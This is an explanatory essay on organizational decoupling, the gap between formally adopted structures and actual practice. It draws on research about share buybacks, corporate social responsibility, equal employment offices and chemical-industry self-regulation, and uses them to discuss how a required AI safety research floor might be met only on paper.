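# Organizational decoupling: when required safety functions exist on paper and when they change the work

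## What decoupling is and why organizations do it

A safety research floor is a proposed rule that would require AI developers to devote at least a set share of their resources to safety research. The resource is usually compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models. Such a rule might change how a developer works, or the developer might add a safety budget, a safety team and a yearly report while its main work continues as before.

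Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does or achieves. Sociologists have studied it since the 1970s as part of institutional theory, which explains organizations by the rules and expectations around them as well as by the technical needs of their work. A company's safety function (the staff, budget and procedures it assigns to preventing harm from its main work) is an obvious place to look for decoupling, because outsiders demand a safety function and its contribution to the product is hard to measure.

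### Meyer and Rowan's argument

The theory goes back to two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that the organization theory of their day explained formal structure badly. Every modern organization has a formal structure, a blueprint that lists its offices, departments, positions and programmes and ties them together with stated goals and policies. The standard account, which they traced to Max Weber, held that organizations build such structures because nothing else coordinates complicated work so well. Yet researchers who went into organizations kept finding that people broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and evaluation was too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure does not coordinate the work, coordination cannot be the only reason organizations keep adding to it.

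Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy, the judgement of outsiders that an organization is proper and deserves support. Laws, courts, professions, schools and public opinion carry ready-made ideas about the parts a proper organization has. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas "myths" because people take for granted that a certain department or procedure is the rational way to pursue a purpose, without checking whether it works in the case at hand. A myth in this sense can be true. Adopting the expected parts helps an organization get loans, donations and investment, and avoid accusations of negligence.

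Safety is one of their examples. Once laws, unions and professions had made workplace safety a recognized field, companies needed safety rules, departments and programmes to look responsible. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Nobody can say what a safety department adds to output, so accountants assume it is necessary and value it at what such services cost elsewhere. Ceremonial adoption means taking on a structure for the approval it brings rather than for its use.

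A company could set up a safety department to please outsiders and still use it. On Meyer and Rowan's account, the gap between formal structure and actual work comes from two kinds of conflict. First, general rules often fit particular work badly. A bus company must serve its required routes even when the buses run empty, a school must teach a mandated curriculum that may not suit its pupils, and a university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. Second, the rules conflict with one another because they come from different parts of society. For example, everyone from the national government down to the individual teacher may claim the right to decide what a school teaches.

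Meyer and Rowan considered four ways an organization could deal with these conflicts openly, and thought each a partial solution at best. It could refuse the outside requirements, but then it would lose support and might not be able to prove that it was efficient either. It could conform to the letter and shut itself off from the outside, until its staff and clients noticed that it could no longer manage its dealings with anyone. It could admit that its structure does not suit its work, which would ruin its standing. Or it could promise reform, which would concede that its current structure is wrong. The stable course is to keep both the structure and the work but loosen the connection between them, so that the formal structure stays standard while the activity varies with practical needs. This leads to the testable prediction that organizations in the same industry should look alike on paper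 and differ a good deal in practice.

Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where buyers can judge the output, because efficiency then decides which organizations survive. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a manufacturer sells, but they can't discredit a high school graduate so easily. Meyer and Rowan placed schools, government bureaucracies, and research and development units among the organizations whose output is difficult to appraise. A rule that requires companies to do research may therefore be prone to decoupling. They added that an organization's technology does not permanently determine how it is judged. American schools, for example, had once provided specific training that people judged strictly by its efficiency, but had drifted towards loosely defined services that people judged by certificates.

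### How organizations protect the gap

A gap of this kind would not last under close inspection, so a decoupled organization needs ways to avoid inspection. One way is to keep its goals vague and define them by categories instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. The organization then has little reason to collect figures on how well it performs. Hospitals try to ignore data on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

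Relying on professionals also helps organizations decouple. A manager who hands work to licensed doctors or certified teachers can point to their credentials instead of checking the work. Much of the remaining coordination happens informally, because applying all the formal rules would produce contradictions. People who can get along with colleagues and settle things outside the rules therefore become valuable.

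According to Meyer and Rowan, inspecting an organization publicly suggests that someone there may be incompetent or acting in bad faith, so it lowers morale and confidence even before it finds anything. It may also produce a written record of inconsistencies. Organizations that depend on legitimacy therefore keep inspections few or turn them into ceremonies. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments often go along with this, accepting credentials and stated goals at face value because that relationship is more stable than one that depends on checking. When authorities do evaluate, they tend to choose work that others run. For example, American federal agencies commissioned studies of social services run by states and localities, but usually did not study fully federal programmes.

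Meyer and Rowan denied that they were describing fraud. They thought the confidence that holds a decoupled organization together is mostly real and commits people to making things work behind the scenes. They also declined to say whether decoupling is bad for society. It produces waste by sheltering activity from tests of efficiency, but people who act in good faith for a larger purpose may serve it better in the long run than people who pursue whatever an inspector can count.

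Their article presents a theory with examples but no data. It explains why a gap can persist, but does much less to explain which of the many organizations under the same pressure will have one.

### Rules that nobody follows and rules that do not work

Meyer and Rowan were mainly concerned with the gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this focus had hidden another gap, which they considered more common and more consequential. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule or structure but does not carry it out, or does so only for show. The unenforced No Smoking sign is a small example. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the rule faithfully, but the rule does not produce the intended result. For example, a fishing fleet may keep strictly to a fixed quota that no longer protects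 the stock because the fish have migrated, a problem Wijen (2014) points out in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*.

Bromley and Powell connected the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency. Organizations now face pressure to bring their practices into line with their policies in more and more areas, from protecting nature to employee morale. In some of those areas, organizations monitor and evaluate the prescribed activity even though it is unclear whether it leads to the goal. Bromley and Powell expected three results: more complicated internal structures, endless reform, and the diversion of resources from the organization's core goals.

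A safety research floor could fail in either way. A developer could relabel capability research (work meant to make AI models more able rather than safer) and count it towards the required share, which is policy–practice decoupling. Or it could spend every required hour of compute on sincere safety research that makes no model safer, which is means–ends decoupling. Regulators could try to catch relabelling with verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a developer regularly reports how it used its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. They could not judge the quality of the research from an audit of hours.

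### Opaque fields and the cost of strict rules

Wijen, a management scholar at Rotterdam, asked when organizations that adopt a standard achieve its purpose. He concentrated on opaque fields, where outsiders can hardly see practices, trace causes or measure results. A shopper cannot tell from a banana, for instance, how the grower treated the workers. His running example is the voluntary sustainability standard, such as the Fairtrade label for farm products or the Marine Stewardship Council label for fish.

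Wijen traced opacity to three sources. Causes may be so tangled that a well-meaning adopter does not know what to pay attention to. Practices may vary so much from place to place that an adopter who copies others copies the wrong ones. And behaviour may be invisible, so an adopter who would rather avoid the expense can pretend to comply. Standard setters have an answer to each problem. They write concrete, uniform rules so that adopters know what counts, and they teach "best practices" to those who lack the knowledge. To discourage pretence, they offer rewards such as higher prices, backed by independent inspection and the threat of losing the label. Wijen claims that without such measures, compliance becomes less likely the more opaque the field is.

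The same measures can defeat the purpose of the standard. Many sustainability standards ban child labour outright, which is easy to state and comparatively easy to check. Wijen cites a report by critics of Fairtrade in which small farmers said that enforcing the ban could cut a family's income and with it the children's chance of going to school. The critics also claimed that the requirement to join a cooperative had worsened the exploitation of some cocoa farmers by the established bosses of the trade. In both cases an adopter could comply fully while the people the standard was meant to help ended up worse off. Uniform rules address only one part of an interconnected problem, disregard differences between places, and rule out better solutions that local people may know. Wijen therefore argues that the remedies for the two gaps conflict, not that the gaps themselves move in opposite directions.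 In an opaque field, closing the gap between policy and practice tends to open the one between means and ends.

He suggested three ways standard setters can ease the conflict without giving up on strictness. First, they can look for side effects before they fix a rule. Instead of banning child labour in a very poor region, a standard might limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide schooling. Second, they can select and train adopters to share the standard's goals, which reduces the number of detailed rules needed. Third, they can keep a short list of universal principles and write separate standards under it for different conditions. The conflict mostly disappears where outsiders can easily see what adopters do, as in athletics, which can have strict doping tests without harming fair play.

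The argument is conceptual, and the two Fairtrade cases rely on one critical report. The cases show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does. Wijen himself describes the research on sustainability standards as inconclusive, since some studies find benefits and others find little effect, no effect, or a negative effect.

In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) criticized the account on different grounds, objecting to the term "means–ends decoupling" itself. They argued that decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's theory, is about how an organization stays legitimate under conflicting demands, whereas a means that does not work is a technical problem of design, cost and performance. They also denied that there are fixed ends from which means could be decoupled, because people often discover what they want only after they see what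 they can do, and they revise their goals as they go.

This may well be right as a point about theory, but an organization can still follow a safety rule to the letter and cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent, whatever scholars call that failure.

Their other objection, which has more practical weight, is that Wijen's trade-off is too static, because a gap between talk and action may be a stage that organizations pass through. Managers who publicly commit their company to a policy can become "morally entrapped" when critics hold them to their words, and practice gradually follows. Researchers have documented cases of this change, called recoupling, in which a rule that people had ignored comes to govern daily work. Wijen allows for this more than they suggest, since he observes in a note that regular exposure to a standard's goals tends to turn symbolic adopters into substantive ones.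 Neither side estimated how often recoupling happens or how long it takes.

### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not carry out

Decoupling is hard to study in large samples because a researcher needs to see both what an organization promised and what it did. Share buybacks are a rare case in which both are visible. In a buyback plan, a board authorizes the company to return cash to shareholders by buying a stated number of its own shares. The plan sets no date and does not guarantee that the company will buy any shares. Investors in the late 1980s wanted evidence that managers were working for shareholders, and a buyback plan looked like such evidence because managers cannot spend the returned cash on perks or empire-building.

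Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the preceding five years. Over the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9 percent a year of the shares they could have bought under it. On average, they had also left about 57 percent of the shares in earlier plans unbought.

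They expected the gap to be widest where the chief executive had power over the board, because it is the chief executive who loses control of the cash. They measured that power with an index of four facts: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what share of the board had joined after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also looked at whether a company shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own plans, and whether the company itself had a history of not doing so. They first modelled which companies adopt plans and then used that model to correct the main analysis, because companies that adopt plans may differ from those that do not.

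Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans, as did companies with board ties to others that had not carried out theirs. This held even when the tie ran only through the board of a bank or another financial institution. Long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to shareholders' interests, had spread in the same period, and companies that had left such a plan unused were more likely to fail to carry out a buyback plan later. The evidence that a company's own buyback history mattered was weaker, and its separate effect was statistically significant in only one of four models. Most of these effects were stronger when the chief executive was powerful.

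The effects are modest. Going by the published coefficients, companies whose chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average had a repurchase rate about 0.4 percentage points lower per year, compared with an average rate of 9 percent. Board ties had a larger effect. Other things being equal, a company repurchased about 2 percentage points less per year if the companies it was tied to had bought back nothing than if they had bought back everything they announced. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and stock returns, among other things, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, they could not observe intentions, and some boards may have meant to buy and changed their minds.

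Even so, the findings add to Meyer and Rowan's 1977 theory that decoupling protects the organization. Here it also protects particular people inside the organization, who need both a reason to avoid the policy and some knowledge that avoidance works.

In 54 percent of the CEO incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac examined in their earlier research, the company never granted any shares. Westphal and Zajac (1994) found in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* that this gap between adoption and use was most common in companies with powerful chief executives and in companies that had performed poorly. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans. Westphal and Zajac suggested that later adopters may have wanted the legitimacy that having a plan had come to confer by then.

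Investors could in principle have stopped this, but *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), a study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, reported that purely symbolic steps of this kind could bring significant gains in share price. This partly answers an old question from the sociologists Tolbert and Zucker, recalled by Haack and Schoeneborn, about how a structure could keep its symbolic power once people widely know that it changes nothing. The symbolic steps also made more substantive reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. An empty policy can therefore do harm by taking the place of one that might have worked.

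A later study by the same two scholars covered 463 large companies and how investors responded to 860 buyback plans that those companies announced between 1980 and 1994. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), a summary from Zajac's business school, the response was negative in the early 1980s and turned positive in the middle of the decade, when investors came to see managers as self-interested agents who needed restraint. It then became still more favourable while the proportion of plans that companies carried out was falling. The completion figures were public, but hardly anyone compared them with the announcements. In their 2001 article, Westphal and Zajac had suggested why investors might not learn from the record: an investor who doubts a plan still has to guess what other investors will think of it, and past announcements had pushed prices up. In addition,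 the many finance scholars who studied buybacks in those years had not examined whether companies completed them, so investors had little prompting to check.

### Faking it and muddling through

The buyback studies focus on the chief executive's motives. But large companies have many managers, who do not always agree on what a policy means. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) asked why companies under the same pressure respond so differently. They studied 17 multinational corporations in seven sectors. They matched the companies by industry and size in groups of two or three, each with at least one company that carried out its corporate social responsibility policies more consistently than the rest. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they held 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators, unions and community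 organizations.

On paper the companies were nearly identical. All 17 mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published a code of ethics and reported on their social and environmental performance under a common set of guidelines. Sixteen had joined the United Nations Global Compact. Its members promise to follow a range of responsible practices, but the Compact does not certify that they do. The researchers measured practice by whether social goals were part of company targets, managers' appraisals, strategic decisions and daily operations. Seven companies implemented their policies consistently, five did so in part and five did not. The one company that had not joined the Compact was among those that implemented their policies most fully.

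The researchers then considered four circumstances and looked for combinations of them that went with each outcome. The first was how easily companies in a sector could hide what they did, which the researchers judged by comparing outsiders' ratings of companies with those of a specialist agency that had better data. Outsiders were consistently too generous to companies in banking and food but well informed about those in chemicals and high technology. The other three circumstances were how far outsiders agreed about what companies in the sector owe to society, how far a company's own managers agreed about it, and whether those managers saw social responsibility mainly as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risk.

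Two combinations of conditions were associated with decoupling. In the one Crilly and colleagues call "faking it", outsiders could see little of what the company did, managers treated social responsibility as a way to limit risk, and managers disagreed among themselves. Three companies fit this pattern, one each in food and drink, energy and mining. All three had put their social responsibility unit under communications or corporate relations. An executive at the food company said, "We have received reputation awards but need to change our internal behavior."

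In the other combination, "muddling through", outsiders made conflicting demands and managers disagreed with each other. Two high-technology companies and a chemicals company fit this description, although outsiders in their sectors were relatively well placed to notice failures. Crilly and colleagues found little sign that headquarters meant to deceive anyone. Regions and business units had wide discretion and interpreted the policy in their own ways, or the policy failed to reach distant sites. A member of an environmental group who had visited one company's factories in China thought the head office did not know enough about conditions there.

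Muddling through fits neither of the earlier explanations. Meyer and Rowan supposed that outsiders prefer not to look, and Westphal and Zajac supposed that someone at the top gains from the gap. In this case outsiders did look, and nobody at the top had planned the gap. Closer inspection would presumably help more with a company that fakes compliance than with one whose managers cannot agree on what compliance is. The researchers also warned that aggressive campaigns may lead executives to satisfy the letter of a demand and spend their money on politics.

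Poor visibility did not always stop companies from carrying out their policies either. In the food sector, one company only pretended to carry out its policy, but another did so fully. Managers at the second company concluded that showing its practices would win partners, because outsiders distrusted all the companies and could not tell good ones from bad. Managers at an energy company had reached the same conclusion. Three other companies implemented their policies because their managers shared a settled view of what the company owed to society, even though outsiders disagreed sharply in two of those cases.

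Seventeen companies is a small sample for conclusions of this kind, and the distinction between faking and muddling rests entirely on six of them. The two combinations account for a good part of the decoupling in the sample (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), but four of the ten companies that fell short fit neither. One of these was a mining company that activists often targeted. Its executives agreed with one another that the company's responsibilities were narrow, and they gave the policy little money. Another was a bank that had every characteristic of a company that implements for business reasons, but its record was mediocre when the researchers visited. It had adopted its policy only in 2004, much later than the rest, and its ratings improved afterwards. With a single round of interviews, the researchers could not tell whether a company's gap between policy and practice would last or the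 company was just slow to start.

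## Equal employment offices in American firms

Since the 1960s, American employers have set up offices, plans and training courses in response to laws against discrimination. Over the same decades, the federal government has collected yearly figures on who holds which jobs in medium-sized and large private workplaces. Researchers can therefore compare what companies adopted with what happened to their workforces over a much longer period than one round of interviews can cover.

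### A law that left compliance undefined

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Employers could not look up which steps would be enough to comply, which left those who only wanted to appear compliant with many options. According to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* that laws on the employment relationship tend to be ambiguous in this way. Organizations must then decide for themselves what the law means and how to measure compliance. An equal employment office suits that situation because outsiders can see it and a company can open one without first settling what counts as discrimination.

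Presidential orders also required companies that sold to the government to take affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit and promote people from groups that employers had excluded. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) contrast the enforcement of these orders with lawsuits under the Civil Rights Act. Lawsuits make discrimination costly, and employers came to see them as the main threat. The Labor Department office that oversaw affirmative action could not sue, but it could carry out compliance reviews, in which officials examined a contractor's employment practices and tried to change routines that might discriminate. It could also ask for back pay or bar a company from government contracts.

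Large military contractors created the first special equal opportunity positions after President Kennedy's affirmative action order of 1961, as Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) report in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*. More employers hired antidiscrimination specialists in the 1970s to work out how to comply with the law. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, attribute this to active federal enforcement combined with uncertainty about what compliance required.

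Contractors got more specific instructions. From 1971 they had to write affirmative action plans, in which they compared their workforce each year with the labour market and set goals and timetables. They also had to put in charge a staff member with authority, resources and access to top management. Even so, 7 percent of the contractors that Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly later surveyed had never had a plan.

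Equal employment offices were only part of employers' response to civil rights law. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, studied personnel practices in 52 organizations and linked the spread of grievance procedures to the civil rights mandates of the 1960s, which had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate. Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues (1993), in *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets*, used data from 279 organizations and attributed the spread of formal promotion systems after 1964 to equal opportunity law. Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, also studied 279 organizations and found that new legal rights led employers to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments. Middle managers later stopped connecting these departments with the law and justified them in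 purely economic terms.

The economic justification proved useful when the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s. By then, the programmes already had supporters inside companies. *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018) describes how trainers began to argue that women and minorities would soon be the backbone of the workforce, and that employers needed "diversity training" to make good use of them. By 2005, 65 percent of large firms offered it.

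The structures outlived the pressure that had produced them, which could mean that they had become useful or merely habitual. Data on adoption cannot show which. Dobbin, Edelman and colleagues (1988) pointed out in *The Expansion of Due Process in Organizations* that they had measured whether organizations adopted procedures and offices, not how much anyone used them, so such data cannot distinguish a busy equal employment office from an idle one.

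### How courts came to accept the employers' structures

When an employee sues, a court can examine whether the employer's procedures are only for show. Edelman came to argue that judges increasingly failed to do this. She called the process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organizations the law is meant to govern. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) traces the process from the workplace to the courtroom.

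The process starts with an ambiguous statute, which personnel managers, consultants and lawyers interpret for employers. These advisers' services become more valuable if the legal risk looks large. Employers adopt the measures they recommend, such as antiharassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Other employers copy them, until a company without these measures looks careless. Managers then adapt the legal duty to ordinary management aims. For example, they may treat a discrimination complaint as a quarrel to smooth over quickly, whatever its legal merit.

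If an employee goes to court anyway, the employer's lawyers present the policies in their defence as proof that the company treats people fairly. Judges share the general belief that a proper organization has such policies, which is the kind of belief Meyer and Rowan called a myth, and they infer fair treatment without testing whether the policies work. Each such ruling gives other employers another reason to adopt the same structures.

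In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the last part of this account on 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, in which a judge infers from a structure's existence that the employer did not discriminate, without meaningfully examining the structure. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the employee lacked clout, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on features of the organization that nobody could observe directly. The latter finding fits Wijen's account of opaque fields, since a judge who can't see how managers decide will look at the visible structures, which the employer designed.

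*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) also found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way. It used the same set of opinions as the 2011 article, so it is not independent confirmation. It is also hard to tell cause from effect within a single opinion. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the grievance procedure as one more reason, and an employer with a good grievance procedure may actually discriminate less.

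Judicial opinions are also an incomplete record of disputes, because a case that settles early may never produce one. The rise in deference therefore describes only the disputes that judges wrote about. *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?* (2010) avoided this problem by following federal employment discrimination suits from their filing, for the years 1988 to 2003, but it examined how cases ended, not how judges reasoned about company policies.

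Edelman thought that symbolic compliance is most likely where the law is ambiguous, results have no clear measure, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants interpret the law for organizations. In employment, results are partly measurable. Acts of discrimination are hard to count, but anyone with access to the federal figures can count how many managers are women or black and use those counts to check whether the structures that courts accepted had changed anything.

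### Seven practices in 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly drew a random sample of private workplaces from the federal reports and asked a personnel manager at each one which practices it had used and when each started and stopped. They completed 833 interviews, a response rate of 67 percent, and kept the 708 workplaces with good enough data. The records run from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years per workplace. In the average workplace, the share of management jobs held by white men fell from 81 to 61 percent over the period. The share held by white women rose from 16 to 26 percent, by black women from 0.4 to 2 percent, and by black men from 1 to 3.1 percent.

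The researchers compared seven practices, which reflect different ideas about what holds people back:

- Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff make somebody responsible for progress.
- Diversity training and diversity evaluations, which rate managers on their record, are supposed to reduce managers' bias.
- Networking and mentoring programmes are supposed to give women and minorities the contacts that white men already have.

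To estimate the effect of each practice, they used a model of this form:

$$\ln\frac{p_{i,t+1}}{1-p_{i,t+1}} = a_i + b_t + \sum_k \beta_k D_{k,i,t} + \text{controls}$$

Here $p$ is a group's share of the managers at workplace $i$, measured a year after the practices. $D_k$ is 1 in every year that practice $k$ is in place and 0 otherwise. The term $a_i$ accounts for a workplace's unchanging traits, such as its industry or a long-standing commitment to diversity, and $b_t$ accounts for whatever affected all workplaces in a given year. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the group's share divided by everyone else's share. For white women, the coefficient on a diversity committee is 0.175. Since $e^{0.175}$ is about 1.19, their odds rise by 19 percent, which raises a share of 23.0 percent to 26.2 percent.

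The first figure in each cell of the table is the average percentage of managers who belonged to the group when workplaces adopted the practice. The second is the percentage the model predicts with the practice in place. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Practice | White men | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 78.3 to 76.9* | 13.2 to 14.2* | 1.7 to 1.7 | 2.4 to 2.5* |
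| Diversity committee | 63.0 to 61.1* | 23.0 to 26.2* | 1.4 to 1.8* | 2.0 to 2.2* |
| Diversity staff | 72.4 to 71.3 | 15.7 to 17.1* | 1.4 to 1.6* | 2.1 to 2.4* |
| Diversity training | 68.7 to 67.9 | 19.4 to 19.4 | 1.7 to 1.6* | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| Diversity evaluations | 72.0 to 72.6 | 16.0 to 16.8* | 1.7 to 1.7 | 2.4 to 2.2* |
| Networking | 70.2 to 68.4* | 19.3 to 20.6* | 1.4 to 1.4 | 2.0 to 1.8* |
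| Mentoring | 69.0 to 68.8 | 21.6 to 21.5 | 1.7 to 2.1* | 2.1 to 2.2 |

Committees and full-time staff were the only practices followed by gains for all three disadvantaged groups (white women, black women and black men). Affirmative action plans helped white women and black men. Training had no measurable effect for white women or black men, and was followed by a small decline for black women. Evaluations and networking helped white women slightly but were followed by declines for black men.

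Even the better practices changed little in absolute terms. A committee raised black women's share of management by almost 30 percent, but from a base of 1.4 percent. For black men, the gain from a committee was one more black man among every 500 managers. The federal reports put every job above first-line supervisor into a single category, so the study cannot show whether anyone became an executive.

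Most employers had chosen weaker practices. By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had diversity training, 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time diversity staff. Employers seem to have carried out the training in earnest, so the problem looks like means–ends decoupling. Among workplaces that trained managers, 70 percent made the training mandatory for them. Live instructors taught 98 percent of the programmes, and 80 percent of the programmes covered the law.

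Formal personnel systems may belong in the same category. These are the written promotion rules, job descriptions and pay grades that employers adopted partly because of equal opportunity law. In the study's main model, each additional such policy was associated with about 1.5 percent lower odds for black women and black men. Kalev and colleagues suggested that formal rules can lead employers to require more education than a job needs.

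### Why making somebody responsible did more than training

Kalev and colleagues started from an old observation that workers in organizations tend to ignore newly announced goals and carry on with their old routines. An academic department may advertise every post openly while its chair still asks friends for names. Managers with production quotas and financial targets usually put those first, and if everyone is responsible for diversity, no particular person is accountable for neglecting it. Managers who attend a training session on bias return to the same quotas afterward.

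A person or committee responsible for equal employment can do things that a trained manager can't do alone. An affirmative action officer reviews the figures every year, identifies the departments that are falling behind and raises the problem with their managers. A committee brings together people from different departments, who can look for the cause of a problem and change practice in their own units. For instance, a task force at the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche set up groups to analyse the gap between men and women, recommend remedies and monitor the results.

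By the same reasoning, the other practices should work better when somebody is in charge of them. A mentoring programme, for example, needs someone to match people and notice when the meetings stop. To test this, the researchers combined plans, committees and staff into one variable and checked whether the other four practices had different effects in workplaces with at least one of the three.

The effects of mentoring, training, evaluations and networking differed depending on whether anyone was responsible, but not consistently. Without anyone responsible, mentoring had no clear effect on black women's odds of being managers. With someone responsible, the coefficients imply a rise of about 35 percent. For white women, the effect of training changed from a small, statistically uncertain loss to a gain of about 7 percent, and the effect of evaluations improved similarly. Networking was still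 estimated to reduce black men's odds, but by about 5 percent instead of 16 percent. Only four of the twelve combinations of practice and disadvantaged group improved by a statistically significant margin. For black men, the estimated effect of mentoring was better where nobody was responsible, although that difference could be due to chance.

Government oversight improved some practices too. In workplaces without federal contracts, white women's odds fell by about 9 percent after training and black women's by about 11 percent. Among contractors, white women's odds rose by about 11 percent and black men's by about 9 percent, while black women's barely fell. Kalev and colleagues thought this was because contractors usually have to put someone in charge of compliance. But diversity staff helped black women and black men less among contractors than elsewhere.

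Becoming a contractor brought a legal duty of affirmative action but did not by itself increase the share of managers from any of the three groups. Only 32 percent of the contractors had ever gone through a compliance review. After a review, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8 percent for both white women and black men. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups, the largest being about 15 percent for white women. These effects are similar in size to those of the better internal practices. Because the model already accounts for internal practices, enforcement seems to have done more than prompt companies to adopt structures.

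### Did the practices cause the change?

Companies chose whether to adopt committees or training, rather than having them assigned in an experiment, and a company that appoints a diversity committee may be one that would have promoted more women anyway. Comparing each workplace with itself over time removes stable differences between companies, but not changes in a company's commitment to promoting women. For example, a new chief executive might appoint a committee and also start promoting women directly, in which case the committee's estimated effect would include the effect of the chief executive's decisions.

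Kalev and colleagues added markers for the two or three years before each adoption to check whether an earlier event, such as a threatened lawsuit, had produced both the new practice and the new promotions. The estimates hardly changed. They also repeated the analysis for each practice using only workplaces that ever adopted it, so that companies with no interest in the practice could not distort the comparison, and the results were similar. When they allowed for errors that carry over from one year to the next, most findings held, but the evidence that affirmative action plans changed white men's and white women's shares became weaker.

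The researchers also considered relabelling. An employer can improve its federal report by calling a clerk a manager, just as a lab could appear to meet a required share of safety research by relabelling other work. They argued that widespread relabelling would have reduced the number of black workers reported in lower jobs, and earlier research had generally not found such a reduction. When they removed the few workplaces with sudden jumps in female or black managers, the results stayed the same.

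Another worry was that a personnel manager in 2002 might not know exactly when a practice began in 1978. Analyses limited to the years after 1990 led to the same overall conclusions.

These tests would still miss a company that became committed in the same year it adopted a practice. But some evidence suggests that commitment does not fully explain the results. Committees, which need no extra staff or expensive consultants, had some of the broadest effects, while training, which can cost a lot, had almost none. If commitment were the full explanation, the costly practices should have looked best, because only committed companies would pay for them. Early adopters also got no better results than later ones, as they should have if they were the sincere ones, which early adopters tended to be with the incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied.

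The comparison between practices is therefore more convincing than the exact size of any one effect. The study is less clear about how responsibility works, because the survey recorded whether a committee or office existed, not what it was allowed to do. Some committees may have met once a year and others may have had influence with the chief executive, and the estimates average over them. This limits the study as evidence of how much power a committee needs, including safety committees at AI companies.

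Earlier studies were less encouraging. Edelman and Petterson (1999), as cited by Kalev and colleagues, found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but that they expanded recruitment programmes for women and minorities, which did increase it. The 2006 study controlled for such programmes and still found an effect of full-time staff, so staff may also increase diversity in ways other than recruitment. In both studies, an office matters mainly because of what it gets others to do.

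In later work, the same group was more critical of formal policies and more hopeful about some alternatives. Kalev and Dobbin, in *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, followed more than 800 firms over more than three decades and concluded that "paper" policies often have adverse effects. They called task forces, mentoring and targeted recruitment led by managers "hugely effective". For mentoring, that claim is much stronger than the 2006 results support, since they showed a clear benefit only for black women. In 2018, Dobbin and Kalev concluded that hundreds of studies going back to the 1930s suggest training does not reduce bias or change behaviour at work. The case against training thus draws on much research by others, whereas much of the case for assigned responsibility comes from this group's own surveys of employers.

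## Environmental self-regulation at industrial plants

Since 1987, American manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, so researchers can compare a company's environmental promises with its pollution, much as Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared diversity practices with federal employment figures. They can also compare different ways of checking those promises. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code, at first let each company assess itself. Under ISO 14001, an international standard, an outside auditor reviews a plant's environmental management. Under an EPA policy on self-policing, plants look for their own violations and report them to a regulator that may still inspect them.

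### Responsible Care before outside checks

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade association, created Responsible Care in October 1989. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so even a careful company suffered from others' conduct. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

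King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the chemical industry's reputation was an unusual shared resource. Fishermen who overfish lose part of their own catch, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly through the industry's reputation, which a trade association can defend by working on public perception instead of reducing pollution.

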